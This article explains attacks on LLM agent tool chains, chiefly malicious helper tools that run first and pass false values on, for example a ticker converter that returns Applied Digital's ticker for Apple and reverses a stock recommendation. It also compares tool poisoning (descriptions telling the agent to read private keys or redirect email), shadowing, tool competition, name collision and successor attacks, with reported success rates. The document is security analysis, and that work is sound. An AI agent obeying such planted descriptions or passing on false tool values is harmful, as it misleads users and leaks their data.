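# Malicious helper tools that run before a legitimate tool in an LLM agent's tool chain

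## How an LLM agent chooses and chains its tools

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments. A tool is ordinary software, such as a web search or a function that sends email, which the program runs when the model calls it. The documentation of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, defines an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task. Agents need tools because many tasks require more than generating text. A model can draft an email, for example, but it needs tools to send the email or look up this morning's share price.

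Many of these tools come from outside developers, and the model chooses among them by reading short descriptions that those developers wrote. An attacker can therefore publish a tool described as preparing another tool's input, hoping that agents will call it first and pass its false result to the other tool. The attack relies on the same process that agents use to choose and chain legitimate tools.

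### What the model sees of a tool

*Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues from the February 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, divides a tool into four parts: its name, a description that tells the model what the tool does and when to use it, the arguments (inputs) it accepts, and the code that does the work. The arguments are usually set out in a schema, a formal list of each input's name, type and meaning.

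OpenAI's developer guide gives the simple example of a weather tool named `get_weather`. Its definition includes a one-sentence description about retrieving the current weather for a location, and its arguments are a location and a choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit. The definition would look the same whether the code behind it queried a weather service, read a local file or returned the same number every time.

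The model receives a tool's name, description and arguments, but never its code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states this for its Claude models, which receive the schema that the developer supplied and the result that the developer's program returned. OpenAI puts the definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of a conversation, so a sentence written by a tool's author appears in the same block as the developer's own instructions.

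OpenAI advises developers to test a function's definition by asking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only that definition. This is sound advice for a legitimate tool, but neither an intern nor the model can tell from the text whether the code matches the description.

### The loop

The model runs nothing itself. It writes a structured request, and the surrounding program acts on it. With the details of particular products left out, one pass goes as follows:

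1. The program sends the model the user's request together with the names, descriptions and arguments of the available tools.
2. The model either answers the user or names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The program runs the tool's code with those arguments.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, with the tool's output added at the end.
5. The model reads the longer text and chooses again.

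The loop stops when the model replies without requesting a tool. Agents built with LangChain's `create_agent` function follow the same pattern, adding each tool result to the list of messages and calling the model again. A model may also request several tools at once. Developers can force a particular tool or forbid all of them, but by default the model chooses whether to use tools and which ones.

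Li and colleagues put this into a compact notation. A tool is t = (d, f, arg), where d is the description, f the code and arg the arguments. (The name drops out of the notation, though the model does read it.) The pool of tools, T, is the set of all tools loaded into the agent, and D is the set of their descriptions. Sᵢ is the agent's context at step i: everything in the conversation so far. Each step then has two operations:

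- Tᵢ = select(Sᵢ, D). The agent picks one or more tools on the basis of the context and the descriptions.
- sᵢ = exec(Tᵢ, Sᵢ). The agent runs the chosen tools with their arguments and adds the output to the context.

The agent does not use the code f to select a tool. Two tools with the same description but different code are therefore interchangeable during selection, and any difference between them appears only after one has run. Because D covers the whole pool, adding a single tool changes an input to every later selection, whatever the task.

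An agent's control flow is the order in which it runs its tools during a task. In conventional software, a programmer fixes that order in advance, or at least the branches it can take. An agent selects its tools one at a time, and two users who ask nearly the same thing can get different sequences from the same pool of tools.

### An honest example

The slides for the conference talk by Li and colleagues illustrate the loop with a user who mentions a net worth of $3,000 and asks whether to buy Apple's stock now. The agent has three tools. The model plans to find financial news with YahooFinance, then fetch prices with StockDataAPI, and then do the analysis with DataAnalyst.

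The first call is to YahooFinance, which, according to its description, takes a company ticker, the short code under which an exchange lists a share. The user wrote only "Apple". Li and colleagues call this missing information a knowledge gap. In this case the model fills the gap from memory, because it learned in training that Apple's ticker is AAPL, and writes AAPL into the argument.

The program runs YahooFinance and adds the news about Apple to the context. It then runs StockDataAPI and adds the returned price, $230. Finally, it runs DataAnalyst, which reports that the price is too high and that the user should wait for a better chance.

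The answer here was correct because the model supplied the right ticker, AAPL, but nothing in the chain checked it. YahooFinance receives a ticker but not the user's question, so it cannot check whether the ticker matches the company the user asked about. If the model had supplied another listed company's ticker, the tool would have returned news about that company without raising an error.

The model can recall Apple's ticker from memory, but its memory might fail for a small firm or one that changed its ticker last month. A developer could sensibly add a tool that converts company names into tickers. The model would then choose between its memory and the converter by reading the converter's description.

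### How a value gets from one tool to the next

In this loop the tools do not pass data to each other directly. For DataAnalyst to use the $230 price, the model has to read it in StockDataAPI's output and write it into the next call. DataAnalyst receives whatever value the model copies.

Recent protocol design relies on this habit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools on outside servers. Its July 2026 version removed sessions, which had let a server remember a client between requests. A server that needs continuity can now return a handle, a short identifying string, and have the model pass it back as an argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement recommends this over hidden session state because the model can see the handle and "thread it between tools". In the shopping cart example in the draft Model Context Protocol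 specification, one tool creates a basket and returns its identifier, and the model is responsible for passing that identifier to later calls. The protocol has no special type for handles, so they are returned and passed back as ordinary strings.

As an exception, some current models can write a short program that calls several tools and passes values between them. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes Claude doing this in Python, which keeps the intermediate results out of the model's context. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar approach in JavaScript and recommends it for dependent calls where code can work out the later arguments. In this approach, the model decides in advance how values will pass between tools and reads only the program's final output.

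How far programmatic calling replaces the ordinary loop depends on the task. Both companies leave direct calling as the default for each tool, so a developer has to opt in. Anthropic also excludes tools that arrive through its MCP connector, whereas OpenAI allows MCP tools. Anthropic describes programmatic calling as a poor fit for strictly sequential work, where each call depends on the model reasoning about the previous result. In its own tests, programmatic calling cut billed input by roughly 38 percent on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools. On τ²-bench, a set of airline, retail and telecom tasks in which each turn makes only one or two calls in sequence, it left scores unchanged and cost about 8 percent more. A short chain like the Apple one therefore gains little from programmatic calling, and the model will often still pass the values between tools itself.

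### Where the pool comes from

Developers rarely write every tool themselves. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two leading agent frameworks, provide ready-made code for connecting a model to tools and running the loop. Outside contributors add tools to LangChain's community tools and to LlamaHub, the collection associated with LlamaIndex.

Both frameworks let developers import tools in bundles. LangChain's GmailToolkit, for instance, brings in five tools through one method call. Li and colleagues report that LangChain's documentation recommends importing such sets over picking individual tools, so that the agent can choose the most suitable tool for each task and cope when one is missing or unavailable. This is practical because a developer cannot foresee every request, but it also means the model may call tools that nobody selected individually.

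A framework supplies code that a developer builds into an agent, while MCP standardises how an agent communicates with a server that someone else may run. The agent requests the server's list of tools, receives their definitions, and sends calls back over the network. The draft specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. It also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so the agent may later have different tools from the ones its developer inspected.

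Anthropic proposed MCP in November 2024, and companies adopted it quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of companies had announced support, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the MCP package was being downloaded over 3 million times a week. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits. The two figures may not count the same packages, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

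### Which descriptions the model reads

In the notation above, the model chooses from the descriptions of every tool in the pool. This is still normal for small pools, but it works less well for large ones. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose definitions took up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) before the user had typed anything. Anthropic also finds that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn.

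Both companies address this with tool search, which lets the model search a catalogue when it needs a tool and load only what it finds. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the developer still submits every definition but marks most of them as deferred. The model sends a query, which the system matches against tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions. By default, the system returns up to five tools and adds their full definitions to the context, and the model chooses from those. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Opus 4.5.

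Products differ in what the model can read before it searches. OpenAI's *Tool search* shows the model the name and description of an individually deferred function and holds back little more than its argument schema. For a whole MCP server, the model at first sees only the server's name and description.

| Set-up | What the model reads at the start | What a search adds |
|---|---|---|
| All tools loaded | Every full definition | Nothing, as there is no search |
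| Claude API with tool search | The search tool and any tools the developer kept loaded | Full definitions of the matches |
| OpenAI, single deferred functions | Each function's name and description | Argument schemas |
| OpenAI, deferred MCP server | The server's name and description | Definitions of the tools it loads |

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, now turns on tool search by default, except for some older models and cloud deployments. OpenAI's Agents API automatically defers loading MCP tools where the model and provider support it. Anthropic notes that loading every tool at the start is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten, so agents with few tools may well still read the full set.

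D shrinks from the descriptions of the whole pool to those in the model's context at that step. A tool whose description is not in context cannot affect the choice, even if the developer installed it. But the search runs over text that tool authors wrote, so a tool's description now helps determine both whether the model finds the tool and whether it then picks it. Once loaded, a tool generally stays available for later turns.

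### Text from third parties

By the middle of a task, the model's context contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The model reads all of it as text and can follow an instruction that came from the wrong source. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by steering the model through third-party text.

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), a commentary by a developer of agent systems, gives an example involving the handles described above. An attacker plants text in a tool's response or in a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work requests. An agent that reads the text while doing its job could then give away a valid handle, even though the attacker never touched the server that issued it. The user did not ask for this and may never see the ticket. The agent fetched the ticket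 through a legitimate tool, so the planted text entered the context as a tool result, where the model also looks for genuine data.

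## What it means to hijack a tool chain before the victim tool runs

An attacker who wrote the stock agent's ticker converter could make it return a different company's ticker. The news tool would then work correctly but report on the wrong company.

Zichuan Li, Jian Cui, Xiaojing Liao and Luyi Xing described this attack in April 2025, in a preprint of *Les Dissonances*. The preprint set out the attacker's abilities in prose, and the conference version of February 2026 added two formal properties. The four researchers placed the attack in a wider family, cross-tool harvesting and polluting (XTHP), which also includes malicious tools that run after a legitimate tool or replace it. Four terms are enough to describe the version that runs beforehand:

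- A malicious helper is an attacker's tool that offers a service useful to another tool, such as preparing its input.
- The victim tool is the legitimate tool whose input, output or place in the chain the attacker exploits.
- A predecessor hijack occurs when the agent calls the malicious helper before the victim tool.
- Argument pollution occurs when the helper returns a false value and the agent passes it on, so that the victim tool receives altered arguments. The paper's own term is "preemptive polluting".

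A predecessor hijack changes the control flow and does not require argument pollution, which changes the data. This distinction matters for several of the borderline cases below.

The word "victim" can mislead, because the attacker harms the user without altering the victim tool's code. The tool's developer could read the logs afterwards and find a valid request followed by a correct response.

### The Apple example with a malicious helper

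The conference slides by Li and colleagues run the Apple example a second time. The user's question is the same, but the pool now contains a fourth tool, Company2Ticker, which offers to convert company names into tickers. In the first run the model supplied AAPL from memory. This time the task goes as follows:

1. The model sees that YahooFinance needs a ticker, and it calls Company2Ticker to get Apple's.
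2. Company2Ticker returns APLD, the ticker of Applied Digital, a different listed company.
3. The model passes APLD to YahooFinance, which returns news that APLD's price is down 2 percent.
4. StockDataAPI returns a price of $36.
5. DataAnalyst calls $36 a great price and recommends buying now.

In the run without the attack, the price was $230 and the recommendation was to wait. One false four-letter value reversed that recommendation, even though all three legitimate tools worked correctly.

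The news and the price also match, since both concern Applied Digital, so comparing them would not expose the error. Finding it requires comparing the ticker with the user's question, and in this chain only the model has both. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, a 2026 audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, similarly treats faults that raise no error as a property of the whole path from agent to tool, so examining one tool in isolation may not reveal them.

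The slides end with the advice. A user who followed it might buy Apple shares at around $230 believing they cost $36, or buy shares in a company they had never asked about.

The slides are an illustration, but Li and colleagues report a similar run from their tests. An agent was looking up Netflix's current stock price, and the malicious tool replaced the ticker with Nike's. They point out that such a substitution could lead a stock-trading agent to place the wrong order.

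### Tool-selection hijacking

One of the two formal properties in the conference paper concerns the agent's choice of tools. Write h for the malicious helper, and L for the set of legitimate tools that the agent is most likely to select in the context Sᵢ. In slightly simplified notation, the helper has the tool-selection hijacking property if

Pr(L ∪ {h} | Sᵢ) ≥ Pr(L | Sᵢ) + ε, where ε > 0.

The property holds when the agent is more likely, by a margin of at least ε, to select the usual tools together with the helper than the usual tools alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent chooses only the three stock tools in 20 percent of runs and the same three plus Company2Ticker in 70 percent. The property then holds for any ε up to 0.5, regardless of why the model prefers the larger set.

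The formula doesn't specify order, because L ∪ {h} is a set. An agent that called Company2Ticker after fetching the news would also satisfy it, even though the helper could no longer affect the news search. A predecessor hijack therefore also requires the helper to run before the victim tool.

The property is also hard to apply if "select" refers to a single step. In an agent that calls one tool at a time, the most likely choice at the first step might be YahooFinance alone. Selecting L ∪ {h} at that step would mean calling YahooFinance and Company2Ticker together, so the model would have to write the ticker before it received the helper's output. The property fits the attack better if the selection covers a multi-step plan, which Li and colleagues allow.

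This problem is practical as well as notational. In tests of the malicious tools with Llama-4-Scout, a comparatively small model, the agent often called the helper and the victim tool in the same message, even though its instructions limited it to one tool at a time. In those cases the agent had selected the helper, but it wrote the victim tool's arguments before it received the helper's answer.

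### Context-aligned execution

The other formal property concerns what happens when the tools run. Let T be the pool of legitimate tools, without the helper. The helper has the context-aligned execution property if, for every context Sᵢ,

exec(T, Sᵢ) ≈ exec(T ∪ {h}, Sᵢ).

A run with the malicious helper in the tool pool looks semantically like a run without it. This distinguishes the helper from a cruder malicious tool, such as a currency converter that returns an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, which would be clearly unrelated to the task. For example, a malicious helper that offers to look up tickers returns a ticker, so its output fits the task.

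Taken literally, however, the property conflicts with argument pollution. The operation exec adds tool outputs to the agent's context, and in the Apple example those outputs contain $36 instead of $230 and advice to buy instead of advice to wait. If ≈ required equal values, no successful pollution could satisfy the property, so the definition would exclude one of the two attacks it was written to cover.

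Li and colleagues give no measure for ≈. They explain it more loosely than the symbols suggest, saying that the helper's function and output should be "aligned with the agent task in semantics". The symbol must therefore mean similar in kind and format. The run with the helper contains a ticker where the task calls for one, followed by company news, a share price and a recommendation. Someone who looked only at the type of output each tool returned would see an ordinary stock enquiry with one extra, sensible step.

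The strict reading of ≈ works for harvesting, the other attack that the property has to cover, and only pollution needs the looser one. A helper that only collects data can return AAPL, and every later value will then match the honest run.

But the looser reading needs a limit, because "aligned in semantics" could cover almost anything. Research on accidental tool faults provides a more precise description. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how e-commerce agents cope when a tool returns a wrong result. It defines a silent error as a result that differs from the correct one in task-relevant meaning but is plausible, fits the tool's schema and carries no explicit sign of failure.

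APLD meets each part of this definition. It has the form of a ticker, it belongs to a real company, and YahooFinance accepts it without an error. One of the seven types of silent error in *RITE*, the "entity near-duplicate", replaces the correct item with a similar but incorrect real one. Replacing Apple with Applied Digital is an example.

An accidental fault of this sort can also pass simple checks on the values. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a tool that returns a plausible amount of money attached to the wrong store. Checking that the amount is positive or within a reasonable range doesn't help, because the agent needs evidence that connects the amount to the right store. Similarly, $36 would pass a range check for share prices even though it isn't Apple's share price.

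Context-aligned execution is thus best read as a claim about how the execution looks. Every step has the expected kind of content in the expected format and raises no error, but at least one value means something different for the user's task.

### Borderline cases

Suppose first that an honest developer wrote Company2Ticker and a mistake in its lookup table produces APLD for Apple. Every step of the run would be the same, including the advice to buy. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how such faults arise. A profile tool correctly labels a user's interest as "local sports", until an update accidentally gives too much weight to the word "blockchain" in a single football video and the tool returns "blockchain" instead.

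A faulty converter doesn't count as an attack, because the definition of a malicious helper requires an attacker. But a single run isn't enough to tell a faulty converter from a malicious one. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the tool's code or a pattern of errors that benefits someone.

According to the preprint, a developer can also introduce untrusted code into a tool by accident. If an honest developer's converter relies on a library that an attacker wrote, the attacker may control the result. It seems more sensible to classify a tool by who controls its output than by its named developer, which would make the converter a malicious helper.

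A second case is a converter that always returns the right ticker, but whose author records everything it receives. YahooFinance gets AAPL, so there is no argument pollution. Recording company names could be ordinary web service logging, since the converter needs those names to work. In the conference slides by Li and colleagues, however, Company2Ticker also has an argument for the user's net worth, which a ticker converter doesn't need, and the model plans to supply that figure in order to use the tool. Collecting data that the agent passes to a malicious helper as arguments is called harvesting, and it can follow a predecessor hijack whether or not the helper's answer is correct.

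Computer security has long distinguished between attacks on confidentiality, which expose data, and attacks on integrity, which alter it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify the code inside malicious tools. Harvesting is an attack on confidentiality, and argument pollution is an attack on integrity. The paper's list of 13 behaviours does not include simply returning a false value. Its integrity attacks include deleting local files and inserting records into an agent's memory, whereas returning a false ticker need not change anything stored on the user's device.

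In a third case, the predecessor hijack succeeds but the argument pollution fails, because the agent calls the helper without using its answer. For example, the model might receive APLD, recall that Apple's ticker is AAPL, and send AAPL to YahooFinance.

Something like this may have happened in the preprint's tests on LangChain's Wikipedia and Wikidata tools. The agent called the malicious helper in every hijacking round, but pollution never succeeded. The published rates don't show why. The model may have ignored the false value, or the victim tool may have returned the right material anyway. With only about five rounds per tool, a rate of zero doesn't prove pollution was impossible. For the same two tools, harvesting succeeded in 80 and 100 percent of rounds. Ignoring a helper's answer protects the victim tool's input, but by then the agent has already sent the helper whatever it put in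 the arguments.

The last case is a helper that returns false values only on some subjects. The project page for *Les Dissonances* demonstrates one with a YouTube search tool, which takes the search words and the number of results as a comma-separated list. The malicious helper builds this list correctly for most searches, but when the search concerns a US vote, it replaces the search words with words about a candidate's scandal. Its output still has the required format and contains no explicit instruction to the model.

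On every other subject, this helper's values are correct, so it satisfies even the strict reading of context-aligned execution. Someone who tried ten ordinary searches would get ten good answers. It is still a malicious helper during those runs, because the term describes a tool by what its author built it to do. Argument pollution is an event in a particular run, and it does not occur in these.

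### What the attacker controls

The attacker in *Les Dissonances* needs one tool in the agent's pool. The attacker writes that tool's description, arguments and code, and may also run a server that determines what the tool returns. The preprint does not assume that the attacker knows how the victim agent works or which model it uses.

The helper receives the arguments the agent passes to it and returns a value. It has no direct access to the model, the victim tool or the agent's intermediate results. Once the helper is available to the agent, the attacker doesn't need to do anything else, and the user only has to make a suitable request.

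*MalTool* assumes a similar attacker, who has no access to the user's agent or tasks. But the malicious tools that Hu and colleagues describe run on the user's own device and inherit the agent's access to its files. Argument pollution doesn't require either, since a converter that ran entirely on a remote server, with no access to the user's files, could return APLD just as easily.

The difference also affects what the attack needs to succeed. Hu and colleagues name three conditions: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code contains malicious behaviour. Code that deletes files does damage as soon as it runs, but a false ticker has no effect until the model copies it into another call. An attacker who uses a false ticker therefore also depends on the order of the calls and on the model accepting the value.

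For argument pollution, four conditions must hold in turn:

1. Loaded. The helper is in the agent's pool. If the agent uses tool search, a search must also bring the helper's description into the model's context.
2. Called. The agent chooses to run the helper during a task that involves the victim tool.
3. Called first. The helper's answer arrives before the model writes the victim tool's arguments.
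4. Believed. The model accepts the answer and copies it into those arguments.

Because each condition depends on the ones before it, the probability of argument pollution is a product:

P(pollution) = P(loaded) × P(called, if loaded) × P(first, if called) × P(believed, if first).

Failure at any stage prevents the pollution, so a low probability at one stage limits the overall probability. Li and colleagues put the helper into the pool themselves, which sets the first probability in the formula to 1. Their success rates therefore apply only once an agent has loaded a malicious helper, and don't measure how often agents load one.

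### Being called and being believed

Experiments with accidental faults suggest that the fourth condition is a real, separate hurdle. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tool-use tasks, tools sometimes failed silently and returned a plausible but invalid value. Across the models, agents reused the value in 42.2 percent of the follow-ups. The rate was higher for some models, such as GPT-5.4 at 55.9 percent. When the tool returned an explicit error message instead, no agent used it as an argument in a later call.

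Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents notice such faults. Six models, none a current flagship, worked through 24 multi-step tasks. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of the trials in which the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 percent of those in which it returned a plausible wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of the trials in which nothing had gone wrong, so some apparent detections may have been false alarms.

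These figures don't transfer directly to malicious helpers. In Kraishan's experiment, a typical silent fault shifted a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropped an item from a list, while an attacker can choose a value that suits the task. The accidental faults were also easier to recover from, because each affected only one call. By contrast, an agent that became suspicious of APLD and called Company2Ticker again could receive APLD a second time.

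Agents can fail to recover from a wrong value even when no tool is malicious. Zhang and colleagues gave ten models the same tasks with either a correct value or a silently wrong one, and the wrong value cut task success roughly in half. Agents often failed to recognise that the value might be wrong. Those that did recognise this didn't reliably fetch the value again, and some that obtained the correct value still failed to carry it through to the final answer. In the Apple example, the model could notice the mistake when YahooFinance returns news about APLD. To give the right advice, it would then have to get Apple's ticker from memory or another tool and repeat both the news search and the price lookup.

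## How this differs from tool poisoning, tool competition and attacks after the victim tool

Several other attacks on an agent's tools could produce the same bad stock advice. They differ in whether the agent has to call the attacker's tool, whether the victim tool still runs, and whether the attacker's text contains an instruction to the model.

| Attack | Must the agent call the attacker's tool? | Does the victim tool still run? | Does the attacker's text contain an instruction? |
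|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor hijack with argument pollution | Yes | Yes, on a false input | Not necessarily |
| Tool poisoning that sends data through the poisoned tool | Yes | The attack needs no victim tool | Yes |
| Shadowing, where one tool's description changes how the agent uses another | No | Yes, in the way the attacker wants | Yes |
| Tool competition | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Name collision or runtime replacement | Yes | No | No |
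| Successor attack | Yes | Yes, but the helper then alters its output | Not necessarily |

### Tool poisoning and shadowing

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in an MCP tool's description. The model reads the whole description, while users typically see a simplified version.

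In the company's first demonstration, the attacker's tool added two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read sensitive files on the user's computer, including a private login key, and pass their contents to the tool in a spare argument. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions when the user asked for a sum.

This resembles harvesting, because the agent passes the data to the attacker's tool as an argument. But the addition tool isn't presented as a helper for any other tool, so the attack doesn't depend on its position in a chain.

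In the second demonstration, Cursor had access to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained an instruction to change the recipient of every email. Cursor sent the user's email to the attacker instead of the person the user had named. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it works even if the agent never calls the addition tool.

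The email tool received a false argument, as YahooFinance did in the Apple example. In shadowing, the model writes the false value because it follows an instruction in a tool description, whereas in argument pollution it copies a value that the helper returned. A log of the shadowing attack might therefore show only the trusted email tool, while a log of the Apple example would show the call to Company2Ticker and its output, APLD.

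*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of tool poisoning that it calls cross-tool description poisoning. In its formal definition, a tool is t = (d, f, arg), and the attacker changes the description d of some tools but leaves the behaviour of their code, f, unchanged. The attack can work without f ever running. Argument pollution is almost the reverse, because d can describe the service fairly while the damage comes from f, which has to run.

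In their example, a user asks an agent to move $5,000 between two accounts. The poisoned description belongs to an account-backup tool that the agent never selects. The description still leads the model to add a step in which a legitimate email tool sends the account information to the attacker. The attack does not change the bank transfer itself.

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The success rate stayed relatively high under five existing defences, so they proposed their own, Tool-Guard. Agents still completed most of the users' tasks. However, the researchers poisoned about 40 percent of the tools in each group of tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who controls only one tool.

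Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) reserves "tool poisoning" for cases where the poisoned tool never runs, which would exclude Invariant Labs' first demonstration. A success rate for "tool poisoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the attack was set up.

### Tool competition

In tool competition, the attacker's tool offers the same service as a legitimate tool, and the agent chooses it instead. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed one such attack, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. The agent they attack retrieves the tool descriptions that best match the user's request, and its model then has to choose exactly one. In one test on MetaTool, a tool-selection benchmark, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96.43 percent of the time.

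That figure doesn't estimate how often an agent would call a malicious helper. A competitor replaces the victim among the selected tools, whereas a helper is selected alongside it. Under the exactly-one rule, a model that picked Company2Ticker could not also pick YahooFinance, so a predecessor hijack couldn't happen within a single choice.

A malicious tool that competes with YahooFinance has to return something that passes for financial news. A malicious helper like Company2Ticker only has to return a wrong four-letter ticker, and YahooFinance then supplies real news about a different company. But the competitor's false news enters the context directly, so that attack doesn't depend on the model copying a value into another call.

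Li and colleagues say their work differs from ToolHijacker because ToolHijacker's benign tool never runs. But their work also covers competition. In one of their tests, an agent running on Qwen2.5 could use either Google Search or a malicious search tool. It chose the malicious tool for all 30 questions, which they attribute to models' preference for certain descriptions.

A competing tool's description can make claims about the tool's quality without ordering the model to use it. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "preference manipulation" as adding a promotional statement to a copy of the legitimate tool's description.

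### Name collision and runtime replacement

In the name-collision attack in *MCP Security Bench*, the attacker gives a malicious tool a name that closely resembles the legitimate tool's, and the agent calls the malicious tool instead.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which a malicious tool copies a legitimate tool's name exactly. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent. The attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. In a "registration race", the script registers a malicious tool under the legitimate tool's name first, so the agent sees only the malicious version. In runtime replacement, the script removes the legitimate tool during the session and adds a malicious one under the same name.

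The study counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and sent it task data. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the registration race succeeded in every run and runtime replacement in 94 percent. Agents finished the user's task in only 17 percent of runs with the registration race and 18 percent with runtime replacement, because the malicious tool tended to stall the work at the first step. Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to how they built the malicious tools, and they don't expect every such attack to be so disruptive.

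Another condition in the same study is closer to a predecessor hijack. The malicious tool's description presented it as a required step before a legitimate tool, which remained available. This attack succeeded in 59 percent of runs on average, and agents completed the task in 81 percent. It was less reliable than taking over a tool's name, but a user would have had less reason to notice it.

In the registration race, the model can't avoid the malicious tool by reading more carefully, because the legitimate one isn't available. Lee and colleagues treat this as an access control problem, since the system that registers tools must control who may use each name. A malicious helper can register normally under its own name, so a rule about who owns a name wouldn't exclude it.

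### Attacks after the victim tool

In a successor attack, the malicious helper runs after the victim tool and supposedly checks, formats or completes its output. Li and colleagues call the resulting change "retrospective polluting". In their example, a legitimate tool called PolygonFinancials fetches stock data. The attacker's tool supposedly validates the data, but raises the stock price by 10 percent before returning it.

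In an attack after the victim tool, PolygonFinancials receives the right ticker, and its correct output enters the agent's context before the altered copy does. Someone reading the log could therefore compare $230 with $253. In a predecessor hijack, Company2Ticker returns APLD, so no tool looks up Apple's price and the log contains no correct price to compare with $36.

The order also affects what data the attacker can collect. A successor can request the victim tool's output, such as the text of documents found by a search tool. A predecessor runs before that output exists, but it can still request details from the user's prompt or the results of earlier tools.

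Whether a helper is a predecessor or a successor depends on which tool counts as the victim. Suppose a price validator ran between StockDataAPI and DataAnalyst in the Apple example. It would be a successor to StockDataAPI, whose output it altered, and a predecessor to DataAnalyst, which would receive $253 as input. Li and colleagues classify a helper by the tool it attaches itself to. Since this validator is presented as a check on stock data, they would call it a successor.

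### Is a predecessor hijack prompt injection?

Researchers disagree about whether tool poisoning, which puts instructions in a tool's description, counts as prompt injection. Invariant Labs and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) both describe it as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. Shi, Wang and colleagues instead treat tool descriptions as an attack surface "beyond prompt injection", because they use "prompt injection" to mean instructions that an agent meets in outside content during a task. This disagreement is about where the instruction appears. A malicious helper is harder to classify because its text may contain no instruction.

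Li and colleagues think that XTHP can count as prompt injection. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Prompt injection means giving a model crafted text in order to change its behaviour.
2. The attacker crafts the helper's description, its argument descriptions and its return values, and the model reads all of them.
3. This text changes the model's behaviour. The model calls a tool that it would not otherwise have called, or passes on a value that it would not otherwise have used.
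4. XTHP is therefore a form of prompt injection.

They add that earlier injections inserted text unrelated to the task, whereas XTHP tools appear useful in context. The software developer Simon Willison takes a similarly broad view, attributing the underlying problem to models' tendency to trust any convincing text.

The opposing argument starts from a narrower definition:

1. Prompt injection requires the model to treat untrusted data as an instruction. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) defines the attacker's goal in this way, as making the model treat text as a "control signal rather than data".
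2. A helper's description may simply be true. Company2Ticker does convert company names into tickers, at least most of the time, and an honest converter could have exactly the same description.
3. The returned value is only data. The model uses APLD as a ticker and does not obey it.
4. Such a helper therefore deceives the model without injecting an instruction.

Li and colleagues themselves support the third premise. They write that a detector misses their tools because the tools' outputs contain no prompts or instructions. Other classifications also separate false information from injected instructions. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) train agents against six categories of attack, two of which are misinformation and indirect prompt injection. In *MCP Security Bench*, every attack through a tool's response directs the agent to do something, and none consists of a wrong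 value alone.

The second premise holds only for some helpers. In one XTHP variant, the helper's description tells the agent when to call it relative to another tool. *We Faked a Tool. It Hijacked an AI Agent*, a blog post about replicating the research, argues that XTHP differs from prompt injection, but the description of its demonstration helper ordered the agent to call that helper first. Under the narrow definition, that description would count as an injection if the agent treats descriptions as untrusted.

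The presence of an instruction is also hard to use as a test. Li and colleagues found emphatic commands in the descriptions of popular legitimate tools, and tool outputs can contain legitimate instructions too. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message asking for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent may have to follow that instruction to finish its task.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, show that the user's request matters as well. In their example, a document contains a request to send a report to a certain address. That request is part of the content to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but sending the report is what the user wants if they told the agent to follow the document.

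Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that prompt injection is more than instructions hidden in data. In their view, many attacks supply a false value that would make the agent's action appropriate if it were true. For example, they describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The problem, for them, is whether the approval is real. APLD seems to fit this pattern, since sending it to YahooFinance would be right if it were Apple's ticker.

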